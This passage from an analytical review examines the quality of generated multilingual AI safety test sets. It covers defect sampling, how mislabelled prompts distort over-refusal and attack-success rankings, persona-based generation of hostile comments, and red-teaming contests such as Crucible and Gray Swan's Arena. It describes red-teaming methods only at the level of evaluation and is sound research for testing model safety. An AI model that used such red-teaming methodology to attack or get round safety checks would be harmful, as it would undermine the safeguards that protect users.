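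Islam and colleagues don't report how many of BanglaSafe's generated prompts the native speakers revised or discarded. That number would show how many faults remain in agent-written prompts if nobody reads them. The agents produced batches of 85 and 485 prompts, which add up to exactly the final 570. This could mean that the reviewers discarded nothing, that the agents replaced the discarded prompts, or that the batch sizes count only the prompts that were kept.

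Two of the researchers also labelled 143 of the generated prompts separately. They agreed on harmfulness for 95.1% of the prompts, and a third person settled the seven disagreements. They agreed on cultural authenticity for only 51.7%, about the rate expected if each had chosen labels by coin toss.

Islam and colleagues explain that the reviewers disagreed about prompts that mix Bengali with English words, which is common in Bangladesh. The researchers kept these prompts because removing them would have made the set less realistic. But reviewers already had written instructions to count ordinary mixing as authentic, so at least one seems to have applied a stricter standard. When reviewers disagree like this about what counts as a fault, having them read every line is less useful.

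### How much a sample can tell

Suppose someone reads n randomly chosen prompts and finds no faults. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 prompts, the bound is about 3%, so AILuminate's official test could still contain about 350 unsound prompts even if a sample of 100 were clean. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are unsound, to match the threshold for AILuminate's top grade, would take a clean sample of about 3,000.

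If the reviewer does find faults, the result is a range:

| Prompts read | Upper bound if none is faulty | 95% range if 8% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 3% to 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4% to 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% to 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% to 10% |

The size of the full set hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A random 300 prompts are about as informative about a set of two million as about a set of 12,000. Each language needs its own sample, though. SEA-Guard's 3,200 reviews would be enough to estimate the overall defect rate to within about one percentage point, but that rate would be wrong for Burmese.

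These figures hold only if reviewers notice every fault. If they notice 70%, a clean sample of 100 gives an upper bound on the fault rate of about 4.2% instead of 3%.

They also assume that faults are independent, which is rarely true of generated prompts. MSafeTemp's evaluation prompts take their harm labels from just 200 original requests, so one wrong label can affect hundreds of prompts. The formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors applies here too. If faults within a request have a correlation of 0.3, ten prompts from the same request give only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Reading ten from each of 30 requests is then equivalent to about 81 independent readings, not 300. Reading a few prompts from each of many requests is better, though even a random sample of 300 prompts would miss about 45 of the 200 requests.

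### How defects change scores

Suppose a test has 100 prompts labelled harmless, of which m are actually harmful, and a model refuses r of them. Refusing the m harmful prompts is correct, but we don't know how many of the refusals fell on them. The true over-refusal rate could therefore be anywhere between

$$\frac{\max(0,\, r-m)}{100-m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\min(r,\, 100-m)}{100-m}$$

On the WildGuardMix part of MSafeTemp, Qwen3.5 27B refused 17% of the harmless prompts and GPT-OSS 20B refused 45%. The table shows how the reviewers' doubts could affect these scores. It is only an illustration, because the review covered few languages and its forms probably drew on the HarmBench part, since only that part has 60 languages.

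| Mislabelled prompts per 100 | Qwen3.5 27B, true rate | GPT-OSS 20B, true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 45% |
| 19 (labels judged wrong) | 0% to 21% | 32% to 56% |
| 35 (all labels not endorsed) | 0% to 26% | 15% to 69% |

With 19 bad labels, we can't tell whether Qwen over-refuses at all, but it must do so less than GPT-OSS. With 35, we can't be sure which of the two over-refuses more.

### When defects change a ranking

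Let f be the share of faulty prompts. For models 1 and 2, let a₁ and a₂ be their rates on sound prompts, and b₁ and b₂ their rates on faulty ones. The measured gap between them is

$$g = (1-f)(a_1 - a_2) + f(b_1 - b_2)$$

If both models behave the same way on faulty prompts, the second term is zero, so the gap shrinks slightly but the order stays the same. Even if they behave differently, faulty prompts can't contribute more than f to the gap, so any measured gap larger than f has the right sign. The gap between Qwen and GPT-OSS was 28 points, which is large enough to guarantee the order if f is 19 points, but not if it is 35.

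The same test shows which differences in attack success to trust. Reviewers judged 3.7% of MSafeTemp's harmful labels wrong. On translated HarmBench prompts, Olmo 3.1 32B had an attack success rate of 13.7% and Llama 3.3 70B had 5.3%. A defect rate of 3.7% couldn't reverse that order. But Gemma 4 31B had a rate of 4.2%, and the 1.1 points by which it was lower than Llama could come entirely from faulty prompts. As models get safer and their rates approach zero, more differences will be this small.

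Mislabelled harmless prompts are especially likely to reverse a ranking, because a careful model and a lax one treat them very differently. Here is an invented example in which 19% of the "harmless" prompts are actually harmful:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Refuses mislabelled prompts | Measured over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 95% | 22.1% |
| Lax | 10% | 20% | 11.9% |

The careful model is better in both respects but appears to over-refuse almost twice as much. At these rates, the models' ranking reverses once more than 6.25% of the prompts are mislabelled. Training models to do well on this test would reward them for answering harmful requests.

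Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between models. Models tested on the same prompts at least share the same faulty ones, but the share of faulty prompts may differ greatly between languages. If 33% of the Burmese prompts and 5% of the Thai ones were gibberish, a model with a true attack success rate of 20% in both languages would score 13.4% in Burmese and 19% in Thai.

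### The case for light review

Having people review every prompt is expensive. MSafeTemp's reviewers had about half an hour for 40 prompts, and SEA-Guard paid $18 an hour. At those rates, having two people read all 216,486 of MSafeTemp's evaluation prompts would take about 5,400 hours and cost about $97,000. Recruiting, training and supervising the reviewers would add to the cost, and the developers would have to pay again each time they replaced the prompts.

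Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them. Neuwinger and colleagues had forms ready in 60 languages and received answers in 11. They relied on unpaid volunteers, so payment might have attracted more reviewers, but few speakers of Maltese or Hausa have experience in content moderation. If developers had to wait for a full human review, many languages would have no safety test, and even a flawed test can reveal a model that fails badly.

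Reading the prompts can also hurt reviewers. Neuwinger and colleagues warned participants about the content, capped each session at 40 prompts, let people skip items and gave them details of counselling services. Under the same cap, having two people read every prompt would take nearly 11,000 sessions with material on subjects such as self-harm and sexual violence.

A larger sample doesn't settle every question. The two Ukrainian reviewers and the two Bengali reviewers disagreed because they had different standards, and reading a thousand more prompts would have produced more disagreements. Defects also often leave the ranking of models unchanged, and the ranking may be all a developer needs.

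Together, these are good reasons not to read every line of a very large set. They are weaker reasons for reading nothing, since the most damaging problems in SEA-Guard and MSafeTemp were common enough to show up in small samples. They also don't justify using one pooled sample for all languages. At the same pace, two people would each need about seven hours to review BanglaSafe's 570 generated prompts, so the time needed is a poor reason to skip full review of a small set.

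### A review plan

A developer with a large multilingual set could get most of the benefit of human review from the following steps:

1. **Read the shared ingredients in full.** MSafeTemp has only 200 original requests behind its evaluation prompts, and one wrong label there spreads to every language. Its lists of local names and groups are also short, with a median of 37 entries per language in the training part. Each entry that the generator used there fills a median of 57 gaps. Neuwinger and colleagues checked these lists by hand in only a few languages, so a few hours of reading could remove faults from thousands of prompts.

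2. **Define a fault and set the pass mark before anyone reads.** Otherwise, developers can decide that borderline writing is acceptable after seeing how much of it there is. For SEA-Guard, that decision makes the difference between a defect rate of 8% and one of 20%.

3. **Sample each language separately, and harmless prompts separately from harmful ones.** A reasonable size is 200 of each, spread over the hazard categories and over as many original requests as possible. With twelve hazards, that gives about 17 prompts per hazard. If a third of the prompts for one hazard were faulty, the chance of seeing no fault among 17 would be only 0.1%. If a tenth were faulty, the chance would be 17%, so the sample can find a badly broken category but can't certify each one. Reading 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts for every hazard in 60 languages would take 288,000 prompts, more than MSafeTemp's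 whole evaluation set.

4. **Use two reviewers who choose the labels themselves.** A third person should settle disagreements, and prompts that remain disputed should not count towards any score. Adding a few prompts with known faults shows how many faults each reviewer misses. The overlap between reviewers gives another estimate. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle faults.

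5. **Apply the pass mark.** One possible rule rejects a group of prompts if five or more of the 200 are faulty. If reviewers catch every fault and the sampled faults are independent, it works as follows:

| True defect rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 63% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 5% | 3% |

For 60 languages, this plan requires 24,000 prompts and 48,000 judgments. At the same pace and pay as before, the judgments would take 600 hours and cost $10,800, about a ninth of the cost of full review by two people. The third reviewer's time would add a little more.

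If 19% of a language's harmless prompts were mislabelled, as MSafeTemp's reviewers judged, the language would almost certainly fail. The developers should then find the cause, regenerate or repair the whole group and draw a new sample. Correcting only the first sample would fix a few dozen prompts and leave the rest unchanged. If the language fails again, they should leave it out of the published scores and report the defect count.

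## Generated and human-written test sets compared

The defect rate of generated prompts is more informative when compared with that of hand-written ones. Hand-written prompts have faults too, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they inspected 160 published ones. Developers also want to know whether people would have written a better test set than the agents did, and in what respect. Few studies compare generated and human-written test sets, and most of those concern subjects other than safety.

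| Property | Evidence from safety tests | Evidence from other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Ratings of generated harmful comments, with no human-written ones beside them | Ratings of reading questions from both sources |
| Difficulty | Four content detectors, and chatbots' answers to one set of Bengali prompts | Five models answering reading questions |
| Variety | Embeddings of harmful comments | Embeddings of questions about documents |
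| Ranking of models | Four content detectors | Reading, document and retrieval questions |

### Harmful comments for testing detectors

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin et al., ACL 2026) uses language models to write hostile Reddit comments for testing content detectors, the programs websites use to find abuse.

Each persona has two parts. The first is a profile with a username, a short biography, interests, favourite forums and usual comment length. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 of these profiles, each from a real Reddit thread and a few forum names drawn at random from a list of 30,472. The second part describes how the person causes trouble, for example by raising a sensitive subject to provoke a reaction. It comes from one of two fixed lists: six trolling strategies, or the four kinds of abuse in CADD, an existing set of abusive Reddit comments. The system pairs the parts at random, shows a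 model the persona and a real thread, and asks for a harmful reply to the last comment. GPT-4o and two open models wrote 3,000 comments each.

Five people then read 100 of GPT-4o's comments in their threads. Half were trolling, and half came from personas told to be helpful. The raters were right 88.8% of the time individually and 96% by majority vote, with a kappa of 0.70, so people can see the harm in these comments. The ratings don't show whether generated or human-written comments are more valid, though, because telling a troll from someone trying to help is fairly easy and the raters saw no human-written comments.

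Two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled most of the comments harmful. The paper reports an average of 96.8% with personas and 90.4% without, although the figures in its table average 97.4% with personas. Most of the gain came from comments written by GPT-4o, for which the rate rose from 82.8% to 97.2%. The rate for comments written by Llama 3.1 70B was already above 99% and fell slightly.

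The detectors missed far more of the generated comments than of the human-written ones. These are the percentages that each detector flagged, with GPT-4o as the writer and ELF-HP as the human-written trolling set:

| Detector | Abuse: CADD | Abuse: generated | Trolling: ELF-HP | Trolling: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 1 | 50.3 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 5.7 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 43.8 | 0.8 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
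| OpenAI Moderation | 68.4 | 37.2 | 30.6 | 18.3 |
| Perspective API | 90.2 | 65.6 | 48.6 | 19.9 |
| Average | 63.2 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 13.5 |

A second human-written trolling set averaged 24.2%, and the averages for five hate speech sets ranged from 69% to 94%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the older sets have become predictable, perhaps because they leaked into training data or lack variety.

Some comments may have escaped the detectors because they were barely hostile rather than subtly hostile. Lee and colleagues count a comment as harmful if it misleads people or keeps dragging a discussion off its subject. Toxicity detectors may not be designed to detect either, which would lower the scores on both human-written and generated trolling. For the abuse categories, GPT-4o at first refused every request, and it still refused 43.5% after a change to its instructions. The comments it did write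 may be milder than those in CADD, and the human raters checked only trolling. If half of the generated abuse were too mild to count, a detector that caught 63% of the rest and none of the mild half would score about 32%, almost exactly the observed average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may keep models from writing openly aggressive comments.

The finding on variety is firmer. The average embedding distance between two generated comments was 0.920. It was 0.932 and 0.923 for the two human-written trolling sets, 0.893 for CADD, and 0.599 for the least varied set. A second measure is the area the embeddings cover when flattened onto a plane. The generated set scored highest on it, at 152, and the top human-written set scored 135. This measure deserves less weight because flattening distorts long distances and a few stray comments can enlarge the area.

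Some of this variety must come from the threads, since a reply to a post about cameras will differ from a reply to one about pop music whoever writes it. But personas also added variety within a single thread. GPT-4o's replies clustered tightly without personas and spread out when either half of the persona was added. With full personas, Llama's vocabulary grew from 4,044 to 6,776 words, and the variety in its trolling rose from the equivalent of about 4.8 equally common types to 6.5. Lee and colleagues didn't compute these vocabulary and type measures for the human-written sets, so "comparable to human-curated" is supported only by the embeddings.

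These results apply only to detectors. A rude reply in a Reddit thread doesn't ask a chatbot for anything, so a chatbot has nothing to refuse. Persona-guided models can evidently write hostile remarks on as wide a range of subjects as people do, but the study has no data on whether they can write an equally wide range of dangerous requests.

### Valid questions that were too easy

The best direct comparison of validity comes from reading tests. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two tests that people had made with some care. CondaQA tests understanding of what follows from a negative statement in a passage, and DROP tests reasoning about numbers.

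The instructions written for human crowdworkers worked badly on the model. After several rounds of rewriting and added filters, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared generated and human-written questions in random order. They rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. With only 63 pairs in all, those gaps amount to two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP. More strikingly, about two in five of the human-written CondaQA questions failed. A similar failure rate in a generated prompt set would look very bad without a human-written set for comparison.

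The generated questions were easier, though. These are the scores of five models, as accuracy for CondaQA and word overlap with the right answer for DROP:

| Model | CondaQA: human-written | CondaQA: generated | DROP: human-written | DROP: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
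| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Gill and colleagues think the model followed the guidelines more literally, while human writers interpreted them loosely and added their own touches, which made the questions harder. Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. The people who wrote DROP could only submit questions that an older reading model got wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo had no such restriction, which may be why DROP shows the larger difference. Gill and colleagues also removed invalid and ambiguous generated questions before the test but used the human-written ones as published. Any faulty questions left in the human-written sets would make those sets look harder, because no model can reliably give the answer marked correct.

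The little safety evidence there is suggests that generated red-teaming prompts can be harder than human-written ones. Detectors missed more of the generated comments, and BanglaSafe's generated prompts drew harmful answers more often than its native ones. The difficulty of a safety test also depends heavily on which prompts are selected, as SafetyFlow's filter showed.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

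A test that is uniformly too easy or too hard can still rank models correctly, and for many users that is enough. The only safety evidence on this point is in Lee and colleagues' detector scores. The four detectors rank in the same order on CADD and on the generated abuse. On trolling, the two versions of LlamaGuard swap places, and Perspective's lead over OpenAI's detector shrinks from 18 percentage points to under two. The result is mildly encouraging, but four detectors is a very small sample.

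Gill and colleagues' results are split. Both versions of DROP put the five models in the same order. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place on the human-written questions to first on the generated ones. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The value is 1 for DROP and −0.3 for CondaQA. The CondaQA questions covered at most 114 passages, so chance accounts for some of the changes in rank, but probably not all of GPT-4o's rise.

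In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) found that how closely generated questions reproduce the model ranking from human-written ones depends on which model generates them. They gave each generator short passages from twelve existing question sets, ran 13 models on the new questions, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human-written questions about the same material.

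| Question writer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Five models' questions mixed together | 0.91 | 0.61 |

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.92 means a model typically moves about one and a half places between the generated and human-written rankings. At 0.74 it moves nearly three places, and at 0.25 nearly five. Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4.1 in both columns, so the stronger model doesn't always write better questions. The model that wrote the best multiple-choice questions also didn't write the best open-ended ones, and red-teaming prompts are open-ended. To pick the right generator, a developer would already have needed the human-written questions to check against.

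Llama 4 Maverick's first place may partly reflect its role in rewording the human-written questions and supplying most of their wrong answer options, although Majurski and Matuszek report that other rewriters made little difference. They also found that some generators wrote long questions that gave too much away. Every model scored near 100% on GPT-4.1 mini's questions. Most generators wrote questions as varied as the human ones, but GPT-4.1 and some others did worse. In a separate test based on textbooks, the researchers read 120 generated questions and found 111 fully correct.

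Retrieval systems, which look up passages in a document collection and have a language model answer from them, give a clue about when rankings hold. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested such systems on four document collections, with about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions for each. First they kept the language model fixed and varied the retrieval settings, such as how many passages the system looked up. Then they kept the settings fixed and tried five language models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

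$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

C is the number of pairs that both tests rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. For the retrieval settings, agreement was moderate to high on most measures, with an average of 0.84 on the best one. For the language models, it was often low and sometimes negative. Five models make ten pairs, so a tau of −0.2 means that the tests ranked six of the ten in opposite orders.

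van Elburg and colleagues offer two reasons. The generated questions were mostly more specific than the real users' questions, which were often vague, and GPT-4o wrote them all, which may have favoured models with a similar style. With so few systems they ran no significance test. Still, the pattern makes sense. Changing a setting leaves a model's style alone, while changing the model alters how it reacts to every quirk in the questions. If the same holds for safety, a generated prompt set would be more trustworthy for comparing two versions of one chatbot than for comparing chatbots from different companies, which is how people mostly use published benchmarks.

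### Training on generated prompts and testing on human ones

Southeast Asia has roughly comparable sets of generated and human-written safety material. The SEA-Guard classifiers were trained on generated prompts, and Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had already used human writers to build *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark for the same region.

The benchmark has three parts. In the first, people corrected machine translations of existing English prompts. In the second, called "in-the-wild", native speakers chose 1,338 cultural topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them. Despite the name, these prompts were written on request, not taken from real users' messages. The third inserts local taboos into three fixed templates that ask for misleading or harmful content.

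These are ranking scores on the second and third parts, where 100 is perfect:

| Classifier | Human-written: English | Human-written: local languages | Templated: English | Templated: local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-SEA-LION 27B, with no safety training as a classifier | 98.2 | 97.4 | 65.4 | 64.7 |

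SEA-Guard, which was trained on generated prompts, did best on the human-written ones, with a score of 99. The generated prompts must therefore contain much of what separates harmful from harmless in prompts that native speakers write. Training on gibberish, or on prompts that were about the wrong customs throughout, would be unlikely to produce that score.

But there was little room to do better or worse. General-purpose Gemma 3 models with no such training scored 94.2 (4B) and 97.0 (27B) in the local languages, so the 12B model that SEA-Guard started from probably scored between those, and the generated data added perhaps two to five points. On the templated prompts, where there was plenty of room, SEA-Guard did worse than Gemma-SEA-LION, the model that wrote its training prompts. Gemma-SEA-LION is more than twice SEA-Guard's size, and the scores come from two papers whose results for some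 classifiers differ slightly, but the result suggests that the generated prompts didn't pass on all of Gemma-SEA-LION's knowledge of local taboos.

Scores on templated prompts are low partly because fewer of these prompts count as harmful. Many are labeled "sensitive", which counts as safe, and this kind of score falls when harmful items are rarer, even if the classifier is no worse.

Good training data isn't necessarily good test data, since wrong labels do more harm in a test set. The transfer result also doesn't show whether classifiers would rank in the same order on generated prompts as on human-written ones. More than twenty classifiers and models already have scores on the human-written prompts, so Tasawong and colleagues could check this with fairly little extra work, by running all but SEA-Guard's own classifiers once on a sample of the generated prompts.

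### Automation in security contests

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people try to break into deliberately weak AI systems. Automated efforts solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for manual efforts.

Each data point is one user's whole effort at one challenge. Users chose whether to automate, and those who wrote scripts probably had more skill and patience than those who typed a few messages and left. Only 347 efforts, about 5% of the total, used any automation. More than half of those also included manual sessions, and these mixed efforts succeeded less often (63.1%) than fully automated ones (76.9%).

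How Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions adds to the problem. Their first rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. If every request had a 2% chance of working, which is about the site's average, a session of ten requests would have an 18% chance of at least one success and a session of 100 would have an 87% chance, even if the prompts were equally good. When manual efforts did succeed, they were often faster.

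The Crucible data are good evidence that persistence and scripts help to solve security puzzles. But they have almost no bearing on prompt sets, because a contestant needs only one message that works, even if it is unnatural, repetitive and in the wrong hazard category.

### Where testers still turn to people

Some organisations with plenty of access to language models still pay people to attack models. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests, called the Arena, in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the contest that ended on November 27, 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. Gray Swan's own researchers write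 its benchmarks and keep the items private.

Contests like these attract skilled, persistent people by offering a prize for breaking a model, so the attacks represent determined adversaries much better than they represent a worried parent or a teenager in Yangon.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a programme that works with universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Microsoft argues that many of the most serious failures require multilingual or regional understanding that no internal team can fully supply. The first part of the programme gives unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*). The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026,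 *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). Because the labs choose what research to spend the money on, it may or may not lead to new prompts in the languages that need them.

Both organisations may simply want attacks that their own methods would miss, so neither example proves that people write better prompts. Finding such attacks is a reason to use people and machines together.

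### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies both gives people and agents the same brief and runs the two sets of prompts on the same chatbots. BanglaSafe comes closest, but its native and generated prompts cover different cases in different forms, so the two sets differ in much more than who wrote them.

A matched experiment would start with one written brief for each hazard and language, covering harmful and harmless prompts. Native speakers would write one set without AI tools. Agents would generate the other without seeing the first, using personas if the experiment is testing them. Neither side could discard prompts that failed to break a model unless both did so using the same models and rule.

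Reviewers who don't know each prompt's source would then judge its label, wording and relevance, and guess whether a person wrote it. The target models would answer all the prompts in random order. People would have to label a sample of the responses to each set of prompts, because a judge model might make different mistakes on the two sets.

The two sets need to be the same size for a fair comparison of variety, since a larger set will contain more variety just by being larger. Embeddings would measure the spread of subjects, but they tend to miss motives, situations and ways of asking, so someone would also have to count those.

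The analysis should separate a difference in difficulty from a difference in ranking. Let h be a model's attack success rate on the human-written prompts, g its rate on the generated ones, and δ = g − h. For two models,

$$g_1 - g_2 = (h_1 - h_2) + (\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

Suppose the human-written prompts succeed against model 1 12% of the time and against model 2 9% of the time. If the generated prompts raise both rates by five points, the rates become 17% and 14%, and the three-point gap remains. If they raise the first rate by two points and the second by eight, the rates become 14% and 17%, and the order reverses. The average δ is 5 in both cases, so reporting only average difficulty would hide the reversal.

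Prompts from two human teams would also produce somewhat different rankings. The experiment therefore needs a second, independent set of human-written prompts to show how much rankings vary when only the writers change. Without it, nobody could tell whether a correlation of 0.8 between the rankings from generated and human-written prompts was poor or close to the highest achievable.

The experiment would be manageable. It needs about 250 independent harmful prompts per language from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between success rates of 15% and 25%, and about 900 for a gap between 15% and 20%. At the smaller size, five languages would require 1,250 harmful prompts from each human team, fewer than the 2,000 that Tattle Civic Tech wrote in Hindi alone. Detecting a change in ranking between two closely matched models would require more prompts.

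A set of generated prompts edited by native speakers would also be worth adding. In PersonaTeaming's small practitioner study, the people who edited more had more success. An edited set would show how much of the difference between human-written and agent-generated prompts a native speaker can remove in an hour.
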